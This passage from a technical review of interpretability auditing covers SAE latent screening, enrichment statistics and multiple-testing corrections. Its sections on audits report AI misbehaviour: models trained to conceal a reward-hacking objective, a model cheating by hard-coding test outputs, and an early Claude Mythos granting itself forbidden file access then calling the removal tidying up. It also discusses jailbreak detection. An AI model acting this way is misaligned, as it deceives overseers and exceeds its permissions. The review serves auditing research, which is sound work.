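The method also needs only one model for the ranking, whereas model diffing needs two closely related ones. However, the model must misbehave often enough to supply examples, and someone has to recognise the bad answers.

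Dupre la Tour and Mossing screened latents for two behaviours. They used 35 pairs of answers for emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for undesirable validation, in which a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it should not. For each behaviour, they took the top 100 latents by attribution difference and the top 100 by activation difference. They then steered the misaligned model away from each latent and a separate, aligned model towards it.

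For both behaviours and in both directions, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the activation-difference list did, and the average change was larger. The comparison also showed the typical range of effects from steering with random latents. An effect within that range is no evidence that a latent is special. The researchers expect activation difference to do even worse after broader training, when more of the changes are unrelated to the behaviour.

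The same latent ranked first by attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Steering with it also increased each behaviour more than steering with any other tested latent, by 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. The web text that activates it most is long-form political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

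The political argument latent is a point in favour of scanning every latent, because someone searching the labels for validation or flattery would have had little reason to pick it. Its role in the two behaviours is less certain, since a latent that makes any answer more extreme might raise both scores without being part of a shared mechanism. Attribution makes this less likely, because the latent had to be active on the original prompts, but the attribution score is only an estimate, and the steering test does not show which explanation is right.

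### Screening a reward model

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers according to human preferences. Faults in the reward model can therefore pass to every model trained with it. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) screened reward models based on small Llama models and trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was marked as preferred, mainly for safety.

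For each of the SAE's 16,384 latents, they added up its activation at the last token of every sentence, separately for the preferred (chosen) and rejected answers. The contrast score is

score = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

where C is the average of chosen + rejected across all latents. It keeps rare latents from dominating the list. Suppose C is 20. A latent with totals of 60 and 20 scores 40/100, or 0.4. A latent with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores 2/24, or about 0.08.

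GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top-ranked latents were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got the highest rating. To check the ranking, they compared the 100 latents with the highest contrast scores to 100 random ones, and the top group got clearly higher ratings. They also had people rate 500 random latents to check GPT-4o's ratings. The two sets of ratings matched exactly for more than 80% of these latents and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale.

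Relevance to safety is a loose standard, however, because it does not separate latents that respond to harmful answers from those that respond to any discussion of harm. The latent with the highest contrast score got the top rating, and GPT-4o described it as capturing content promoting harmful or discriminatory material. But its contrast score was positive (0.59), so it was more active in the answers that people preferred. Perhaps it responds to the subject of harm, including when an answer refuses to help.

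Shi and colleagues used the 32 latents to score the training pairs, then changed the data and trained new reward models. They did not steer with the latents or ablate them. The table gives results for the smaller model after they reversed the preference in 5% of the pairs.

| How they chose the pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
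| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 latents | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The pairs selected using the latents mattered for safety but not for ordinary conversation. Using the latents to remove the worst-scoring 4% of pairs raised the safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for random removal. The gain was small, and removing more pairs did not increase it. The experiments show that the latents are useful for sorting data, but not that the reward model relies on them for its scores. Neither of the other selection methods was designed specifically to find safety-relevant pairs, so a text classifier trained to find them would be a stronger comparison.

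### Circuits for detecting jailbreaks

Researchers have also tried to detect attacks by screening edges. The workshop paper *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) searched the 1.59 million edges of Llama-2-7B-chat for a circuit that leads the model to accept jailbreak prompts. EAP did not find faithful circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges, but subnetwork probing, which learns a mask as edge pruning does, did.

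The circuit can be used to detect jailbreaks. The model produces the first token of its answer with the circuit's edges removed, and then the complete model finishes the answer. If the answer changes from acceptance to refusal, the prompt is probably a jailbreak. With 5% of the edges removed, the model refused 80% of a general set of jailbreak prompts and 48% of a set about hacking and theft. Using a random first token instead led to refusals 30% and 28% of the time, respectively, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the start of the answer.

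A detector also needs a low rate of false alarms, which Mehrbod and colleagues did not measure. They report that the model without the circuit often began with repeated tokens and almost always collapsed to the same output, so that model might also refuse many harmless requests. Detection may also be possible without a circuit. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found signals in the internal representations of several model families that were strong enough to detect jailbreak prompts, using lightweight analysis and without training the models further.

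### Features missing from the dictionary

A screen can only return latents that the SAE has learned. If the SAE hasn't learned the relevant feature, the ranking still produces a top 100, and the list gives no sign that the feature is missing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known features sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover from artificial data. The data were 100-dimensional vectors generated from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and four types of SAE were trained on them with 3,200 latents each. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good overall fit did not mean that an SAE had recovered the features. The recovered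 features were almost entirely the most frequent ones.

Both the OpenAI study and SAFER used TopK SAEs, the type that did best. Even so, losing rare features is a problem for safety work, because a hidden trigger or a rare form of deception may hardly ever appear in the SAE's training data. The percentages do not carry over directly to real activations, since the artificial data may be harder or easier.

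Korznikov and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. A clear label and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature the model uses. A direction that reliably changes a dangerous behaviour can still be useful to an auditor, whatever its origin.

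The text used to train an SAE affects which features it contains. The open-weight replication compared SAEs trained on different mixtures of text for one layer of Llama. The SAE trained only on general text seemed to contain fewer misalignment latents than those trained partly or wholly on conversations. OpenAI's SAE was also trained only on general text and still contained the persona latents, but it was 16 times as large and was trained on far more data. An auditor with a smaller budget would do better to include text that resembles the behaviour in question.

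### Whether simpler methods do as well

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared classifiers built on a few SAE latents with linear probes on Gemma 2 9B's full activations. They expected the SAE classifiers to work better on new kinds of jailbreak, because a classifier with only a few inputs is less able to learn accidental patterns. The linear probes did better and were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, citing this and other negative results. They still thought SAEs were promising for investigating unexplained failures. In this project, they had used the latents to quickly find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that would have distorted the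 experiment.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the test revealed little about SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not help such a classifier generalise. In his view, the experiment tested the broader claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. SAEs might be more useful where nobody has data that isolates the problem. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that separates a model's own view of the right answer from its prediction of what the user believes. Marks was content to treat SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, but thought that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate decomposition had reason to be disappointed.

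The two sides agreed that SAEs can suggest hypotheses, but were less sure that SAEs do this better than methods that need no access to the model's internals. Auditing games provide some evidence on this. In one game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adopt the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

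Marks later named semantic search of the training data as a good baseline for the problem, though SAE-based methods had at first seemed the best approach. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, and it needs no SAE. Marks took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than researchers had realised. An outside auditor who cannot see the training data cannot use this baseline.

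A single game with human teams is hard to repeat, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for one country's interests and opposition to AI regulation. The agent could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

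With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many opening passages, which the audited model then continued as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model, though they did help with one model that opposed AI regulation. On that model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAE latents, 8 with them, and 15 with the plain-text tool.

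Part of the difficulty was that the agent made poor use of the evidence. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Unlike OpenAI's screen, the tool listed the latents active on 50 generic prompts and did not compare the model with an earlier version. The results therefore apply to that way of using SAEs, and to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a strong model.

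*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between two models using only their answers. In one, a language model described the differences between paired answers and grouped them. The other ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's text. The methods did about equally well, but the language model's descriptions were usually more general. For two versions of a Gemini model, the language model reported that one "uses tables", while the SAE method reported more pipes and hyphens.

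Neither method detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were female. The assumption rarely affected the model's answers to the 1,000 test prompts, and no method that used only those answers could have found it. Behaviour like this is the best reason to examine a model's internals.

### Audits of models in 2026

Anthropic has used latents to search training records for misbehaviour. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers identified latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. An automated pipeline sampled records from the model's training and flagged those where one of these latents was in the top 1% of its activations, then grouped these records and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This combines hand-picking and scanning differently from OpenAI's screen, because the researchers chose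 the latents by concept and scanned the records. The method avoids testing millions of latents but misses any problem for which nobody chose one.

*Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, describes one of the cases. An early version of Claude Mythos inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it was not supposed to change, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying up. Latents for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time. Their activity helps identify the episode but does not prove that the latents caused it. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Anthropic investigated causal questions by selecting latents with gradient attribution, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did.

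In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool that does not use a dictionary. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Agents with the tool also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data, which semantic search requires. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* also reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

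Fluent descriptions can be wrong, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, not a true account of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely. It now prioritises tracing the causes of particular incidents and monitoring for misbehaviour that does not show in a model's written reasoning.

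## Measuring how much prior knowledge raises the hit rate

A good shortlist should contain more of the parts that matter than a random draw from the same network. Researchers often report how many of their selected parts changed the model's behaviour, but much less often test random parts the same way. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the selection helped.

### Hit rate, enrichment and recall

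A part counts as a hit if it passes a causal test with a stated pass mark. For example, a latent might pass if steering with it raises the rate of harmful answers by at least 5 percentage points. The pool is every part that the researcher could have tested. Three measures follow:

hit rate = hits among the tested parts / number of parts tested

enrichment = hit rate among selected parts / hit rate among randomly drawn parts

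recall = hits found / all hits in the pool

In an invented example, a dictionary has 10,000 latents, 100 of which would pass the test. One researcher picks 20 latents by their labels, and 12 pass. Another ranks the whole dictionary by attribution and steers with the top 1,000, of which 70 pass.

| Invented search | Latents tested | Hits | Hit rate | Enrichment | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
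| Shortlist | 20 | 12 | 60% | 60 | 12% |
| Staged screen | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 7 | 70% |
| Random draw | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1 | 10% |

The shortlist has by far the best hit rate, but it misses 88 of the 100 latents that matter. That may be fine for someone who needs only one latent for steering. An auditor who wants to disable a behaviour needs high recall, because the missed latents may be enough to sustain the behaviour.

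The measures are linked:

recall = enrichment × share of the pool tested

Recall is enrichment multiplied by the fraction of candidates tested, which gives 60 × 0.2% = 12% for the shortlist and 7 × 10% = 70% for the screen. A very short list therefore has low recall unless its enrichment is very high or there are few hits to find.

Enrichment also cannot exceed 1 divided by the hit rate of the whole pool. If half of all latents pass, even a perfect selection has an enrichment of only 2. A stricter pass mark raises this limit by lowering the pool's hit rate, so enrichments from studies with different pass marks are not comparable.

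### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison must apply the same causal test to selected and random parts, with the same prompts, passing threshold and number of attempts per part. If a researcher tries 15 steering strengths on each selected latent but only one on each random latent, the selected latents have more chances to pass.

The researcher should draw the random parts from those not selected and match them to the selected parts in obvious ways, such as layer. Latents in late layers tend to have higher output scores, for instance, so a selection that merely favours late layers would outperform a random draw from the whole model. The researcher can get the hit rate for the whole pool by combining the results for the selected parts with the estimate for the rest.

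The random sample often has to be much larger than the shortlist. If 1% of latents pass, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no hits, in which case researchers cannot calculate the enrichment. Even with five hits in a sample of 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, so a shortlist with a 60% hit rate could have an enrichment anywhere from 26 to 180.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI narrowed 1,000 latents to ten by keeping the ten strongest instead of setting a threshold, so their result can't be used as a hit rate. Keeping 20 of the same latents would have doubled the apparent hit rate. They steered with 960 of the 1,000 at only one strength, and never steered with the other 2.1 million or so in the dictionary. They could have measured the missing baseline by putting a few hundred random latents through the same steps with a fixed threshold. Dupre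 la Tour and Mossing did compare their latents with random ones, but they don't report the counts needed to calculate an enrichment.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied a fixed output-score threshold to the 300 latents with the highest activation contrast in each condition. Between 75 and 300 of them passed, a hit rate of 25% to 100%. The paper did not apply the same threshold to random latents, so when all 300 passed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ranking could have been excellent or the threshold could have been easy to pass.

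A hit rate of zero is just as hard to interpret. None of the more than 100 latents that DeLeeuw and colleagues selected by hand stopped the model from lying. With no hits in 100 tests, the true hit rate is probably below 3%. The rate among random latents could be far lower, so the labels may still have been better than chance.

A random baseline drawn from features that have already passed the test can't show how much prior knowledge raises the hit rate. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) told Qwen3-4B to keep a word secret and counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld it. They traced an attribution graph by hand from words such as "hidden" and kept 112 features that flipped an answer when steered. Turning down two of these, for secrecy and for obscuring information, made the model reveal the word in every deceptive case.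 Turning down pairs drawn from eight other common features did so in 45.8% of cases on average. Since those eight had also passed the steering test, the comparison shows only that the two had a stronger effect than other successful features. Calculating a hit rate would also require knowing how many features were tried to find the 112.

### Thirty annotated latents against 4,065

The most direct comparison of a shortlist with a full scan comes from two studies of Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells, with genes as its tokens. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shortlisted the 30 latents in layer 5 with the richest annotation, meaning that their genes had the most and strongest matches in databases of known biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell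 Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did the full scan, tracing all 4,065 latents in that layer that were active often enough to test.

Both studies set one latent to zero, ran the later layers and recorded the change in every latent there. For each of those later latents, they calculated

d = average change across cells / standard deviation

An edge counted if d was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of cells. The table below shows the second paper's comparison of the two searches, with an added row for edges per layer, calculated by dividing the number of edges by the number of layers.

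| | Shortlist | Full scan |
|---|---|---|
| Latents traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Average edges per latent | 1,737 | 343 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Average edges per latent, per layer | 145 | 114 |
| Cells per latent | 200 | 20 |

The annotated latents have about 27% more edges per layer than the latents in the full scan. The raw count is five times as high, but it covers all 12 later layers for the shortlist and only layers 6, 11 and 17 for the full scan.

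Even this is probably too high. The figure of 1,737 comes from dividing 52,116 edges by 30 latents, but the first paper gives 52,116 as the total for 120 latents in four layers. That total must count edges in some narrower way, because the paper's totals for the individual layers add up to about 165,000. For the 30 latents in layer 5, the paper reports 41,684 edges, which is 1,389 per latent and 116 per layer, so the annotated latents have almost no advantage over the average of 114.

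Effects also fade with distance, so comparing the same layers is better. The annotated latents averaged 191 edges to layer 6, against 171 in the full scan, and 62 edges to layer 17, against 63. With only 30 annotated latents, a single one can also shift the average. The most connected had 4,703 edges, and removing it lowers the group's average from 116 to 106 edges per layer.

The difference in cell counts could bias the comparison in either direction. Kendiukhov suggests that using only 20 cells in the full scan made small effects harder to detect, which would lower its count. But when the cut-off for d is fixed, a small sample can also produce edges by chance. If the true average change is zero, the estimate of d has a standard error of roughly 0.22 with 20 cells and 0.07 with 200. The cut-off of 0.5 is about two standard errors from zero in the full scan and seven in the shortlist study,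 so chance edges are much more likely in the full scan.

Converting edges per latent into a hit rate requires a threshold. If one edge were enough, all but 8 of the 4,065 latents would pass, and a selection could barely improve on that. If the threshold were more than 1,000 edges, only 72 latents (1.8%) would pass, and a selection containing only passing latents would have an enrichment of 56. If both studies used the same dictionary, counting how many of the 30 are among those 72 would give the enrichment under a single test.

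The shortlist saved less computing than its length suggests. Tracing the 30 latents took 140 minutes, while the full scan took 17.7 hours on a laptop. Kendiukhov cut the full scan's estimated time from about 20 days by using fewer cells and layers, and by running the unmodified model only once per cell and storing the results.

### Annotation among the most connected latents

Eight of the 20 latents with the most edges had no biological annotation. Kendiukhov takes this 40% as evidence of systematic bias in studies that select latents by annotation. But 46.2% of all latents had no annotation, so the most connected ones were slightly more likely than average to be annotated (60% against 53.8%, an enrichment of 1.1). The difference could easily be due to chance, since more than a third of random draws of 20 latents would contain at least 12 annotated ones.

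Annotation is therefore a very weak predictor of how many edges a latent has. Testing every annotated latent would take about 2,190 tests and still miss 8 of the layer's 20 most connected latents, including the third. An account built only from annotated latents will also tend to make the model look more like textbook biology than it is.

The comparison does not show that unannotated latents are especially likely to be important. It also does not test the rule behind the shortlist, which selected latents with the richest annotations rather than any annotated latent. And a latent with many edges changes many later latents, but may have little effect on the model's predictions.

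### Latents that predict wrong answers

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that predict a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question also help cause it. They compared these latents with random ones in two Gemma 3 language models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Their main measure was the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

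Nourbakhsh and colleagues first trained simple classifiers and regressions to predict errors, margins and uncertainty from latents on eight sets of questions, which gave 81,304 candidates. They then filtered out artefacts, meaning latents that depended heavily on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the options or the text's topic and length. This filter and some other requirements left 2,205 candidates, from which they kept the 300 best predictors. They narrowed these to 55 using a quick estimate of each latent's direct effect on the margin.

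Nourbakhsh and colleagues then applied the same five interventions to the selected and random latents: setting the latent to zero, to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. For each latent, they used up to ten test prompts on which it was most active.

| Tokens changed | Outcome | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or options | average size of margin change | 0.187 | 0.146 |
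| Question or options | share of wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Final token | average size of margin change | 0.154 | 0.237 |
| Final token | share of wrong answers corrected | 0.159% | 0.347% |

For corrections, the enrichment is about 3.3 when the intervention covers the question or the options, but below 1 at the final token. The higher figure is based on 35 corrections by selected latents and 8 by random ones. Each combination of latent and prompt went through five interventions, so the same combination could be counted more than once. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, while the 8 random ones came from 8. Counting each combination once lowers the enrichment to about 1.3.

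The selected latents also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones, so they affected the choice of answer but did not reliably improve it. Some of their effect on the margin may come from the kind of intervention they received. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the intervention's size and context, the selected latents had a clear advantage in margin change only for the options.

The researchers ran the same tests on latents chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers. The result depended even more on what counted as a hit. HalluSAE's latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average at the final token, more than seven times as much as random latents. But they corrected only 0.332% of wrong answers, compared with 0.347% for random latents. A typical HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts and a typical random one on 0.13%, so the two groups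 differed in more than how they were chosen.

The latents HalluSAE selected were also not much better for prediction than random ones. A classifier using its latents scored 0.775, while classifiers using random active latents averaged 0.761, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence for a selection method unless random latents score clearly worse.

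Of the 711 latents that the HalluSAE classifiers used, 95.5% failed the artefact filter in every setting where they appeared. The filter is strict, because a latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, 59% of all latents would fail in any one setting. The HalluSAE figure is still high, but the fair baseline is the failure rate of ordinary latents, not zero.

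### Top-ranked sets and partly random ones

Researchers often steer with many latents at once, usually the top k by some score. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the top 100 latents make the best set. They kept the top 50 and replaced the other 50 with latents drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. They did this 32 times on Gemma-2-2B, and some of the new sets steered better than the original.

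The sets were only partly random. About half of the replacements would have come from the original top 100, so a typical new set shared about 75 latents with it. With 32 attempts, a few sets could also have beaten the original by chance even if most were worse. The experiment suggests that rank is a poor guide to the best combination of latents near the cut-off. It did not measure how latents drawn from the whole dictionary would perform, so it can't be used to calculate enrichment.

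Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the set from 100 to 1,500. Success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, which suggests that many of the later additions had no effect on success or reduced it.

They attribute part of the problem to SAEs splitting one concept across several similar latents, some of which rank low. Their remedy reserves part of the set for latents that point in similar directions to the top-ranked ones. With set size held equal, this raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method. The gains were typically about 1 percentage point and ranged from 0.02 to 4.5, so knowing which latents resemble one another helped a little.

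### No general multiplier for language models

None of these comparisons supports a general figure for how much prior knowledge raises the hit rate in a language model. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made the other equal-sized comparison of this kind, in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, but they tested something else. They trained very small SAEs, with 16 latents each, on the differences between activations from two kinds of text, such as unsafe and safe answers. Language models then described what steering with each latent did, checked the description on new answers and dropped irrelevant or duplicate latents.

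Across eight combinations of model, layer and dataset, 36 latents passed this filter. When the candidates were instead an equal number of randomly chosen differences between activations, only 13 passed. Nobody had used prior knowledge to choose the 36 latents, so the ratio of 2.8 measures the benefit of training an SAE. The filter also selected for relevance and variety, so passing it did not depend only on causal effect.

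Results from attention heads show that the benefit of prior knowledge can vary widely. Merullo and colleagues' 29 indirect-object heads, used as a shortlist for the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 medium, have a hit rate of 86% and a recall of 89%, where a hit is a head in the published circuit. That circuit contains 7.3% of the model's heads, so the enrichment is about 12. In GPT-2 small, only 3 of the 26 indirect-object heads are also in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found for completing the end year of a war. That circuit contains roughly 6 to 8% of the model's heads, so using the indirect-object heads as a shortlist would have given an enrichment of no more than about 2.

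Researchers can measure enrichment by mixing random parts in with the selected ones before testing. If 30% of the selected parts pass, 100 random parts are usually enough to tell an enrichment of 2 from one of 10, since about 15 random parts would pass in the first case and 3 in the second. They are not enough to tell 30 from 100, because the expected number of random parts that pass is 1 or fewer in both cases.

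## Ruling out chance findings and selection effects

Testing random parts alongside the selected ones shows how often parts pass when they are chosen without any special knowledge. It doesn't show whether a particular part passed by luck, and lucky passes are more likely in a large search.

### False positives in a large dictionary

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the part has no effect. Researchers often accept results with a p-value below 0.05, so a part with no effect still passes 5% of the time. If none of the 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o affected a behaviour and someone tested them all at this threshold, about 105,000 would pass. OpenAI ranked the latents instead of calculating p-values, but some latents will rank highest even if none of them has an effect.

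The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 2,100,000 ≈ 0.000000024

At this threshold, about 2.4 in 100 million, the chance of any false positive in the whole search is at most 5%, but many real effects would also fail to meet it. A permutation test shuffles the prompts' labels and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the original. It would need about 42 million shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

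*False discovery rate* control is less strict. It accepts some false positives but limits their expected share of the accepted results. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank k with q × k/m, where q is the share of false positives they will tolerate. They find the last p-value that is within its limit and accept it and everything above it. Here is an invented example with ten tests and q = 5%:

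| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | above 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Five results pass without a correction, four pass with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one passes with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is the looser correction, so it suits the first step of a multi-stage screen, where a false positive only leads to one more test. Makou and colleagues used it at the 5% level for their comparisons between circuits.

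Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate using artificial copies of latents, called *knockoffs*. The study made a copy of each of the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M. Each copy was built to have the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier then predicted the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences from both the latents and their copies. A latent with no real link to sentiment should be less useful to the classifier than its copy about as often as it is more useful. The number of copies that are clearly more useful than their latents therefore gives an estimate of how many latents are falsely identified as linked to sentiment because they are clearly more useful than their copies.

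With a target of 10% false discoveries, the method kept 129 latents. About 13 of them could be false, though the target applies to the average over many studies, not to this one list. The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the latents, and Enkhbayar built them from a normal distribution, which fits poorly when latents are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar describes the other 383 latents as noise or spurious correlations, but failing a strict test is weak evidence that a latent has no link to sentiment.

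Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't show that an association is causal. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to select latents whose activity predicted a model's answers. For questions about languages, 39 latents passed. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Over many ablations in four model–SAE pairs, a probe predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for gradient estimates.

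### What the random variation is over

A language model gives the same next-token probabilities every time it runs on the same prompt with the same intervention. A p-value therefore needs a source of variation, and the choice of source determines what the result applies to. Variation across prompts supports a claim about new prompts of the same kind. If the model samples its answers, variation across samples supports a claim about how it would answer the same questions again. Claims about retrained models or SAEs need several training runs with different random seeds.

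Repeated measurements can be mistaken for extra evidence. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, searched for attention heads that respond to the number of Bs and Cs in a prompt. In three of their four arrangements, the letters followed a fixed order, so each count had only one possible prompt. Running that prompt 96 times gave 96 copies of one measurement, and Li and colleagues reported no confidence interval for those arrangements. The count of corrected answers in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' multiple-choice audit had a milder form of the same problem.

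With enough prompts, a test can also detect effects too small to matter. In Geneformer, nearly every latent changed at least one later latent, so we learn little from showing that an effect isn't zero. A more useful test is whether the effect exceeds a stated minimum, or the typical effect of randomly chosen parts of the network.

Sometimes a finding should be compared with results from another network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. The paper runs a similar experiment on a language model with random weights. Using 300 film-review sentences, it finds directions in the activations that correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05 and a probe that predicts sentiment better than chance.

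A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but it might not remove the probe's success, because even random weights pass on information about the words in the input. To test a claim about what a model learned, researchers can run the same analysis on a version of the model with random weights and see how much of the result remains.

### Hand-picked candidates

A shortlist reduces the number of tests, so the correction for multiple testing is milder. For 20 candidates, Bonferroni requires p below 0.0025. But the count must include every candidate the researcher tried. If none of the 20 has an effect, the chance that at least one passes an uncorrected 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A paper that reports only that one will look as if the researcher guessed well and ran a single test.

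Researchers can also test each candidate several times. Steering with 20 latents at three strengths makes 60 tests, which raises the chance of at least one false positive to 95% if the results are independent. Results for one latent at similar strengths are usually related, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. Changing the layer, the metric or the wording of the prompts after a failure also raises the chance of a false positive. DeLeeuw and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting their failed attempts with deception latents.

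Good prior knowledge makes a positive result more believable. Suppose a test detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false positive rate. If 10 of 1,000 scanned latents have a real effect, about 8 of those will pass, along with about 50 of the others, so 86% of the passes will be false. If 10 of the 20 latents on a shortlist have a real effect, about 8 of those will pass, along with half a false positive on average, so only about 6% of the passes will be false. This advantage depends on the shortlist having a high hit rate, so enrichment is worth measuring.

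### The precedent in genetics

Geneticists once made a similar choice between candidates and scans. In candidate-gene studies, they picked genes whose known biology suggested a link to a disease, then checked whether variants of those genes were more common in patients. Some findings held up, but most of those for complex traits did not. In 2017, Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that candidate genes for schizophrenia were more strongly associated with it than other genes. In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that had each been the subject of at least ten publications on depression. They found no significant association for any of them, despite using far larger samples than the original studies.

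The original samples were often too small, and researchers' guesses about which variants mattered were usually wrong. Many researchers also tried several comparisons and reported the ones that worked. The field moved to genome-wide scans with a standard p-value threshold of 5 in 100 million, a Bonferroni correction for about a million independent common variants. The threshold made findings more reliable but excluded some real ones. Panagiotou and Ioannidis concluded in 2012 that many associations that narrowly missed it were genuine.

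The analogy with genetics fails in an important way, because interpretability researchers can experiment directly on the model. Geneticists comparing patients with healthy people can't change one variant in a person and rerun that person's life, so ancestry or environment may explain an association. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice with only one latent changed, and any difference in the output comes from that change. Retesting is also much faster, since a few thousand new prompts may take minutes, so a false positive need not survive for years if someone retests it. Rankings based only on activations are closer to the genetic studies, because they are still correlations.

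### Why the top of a ranking overstates effects

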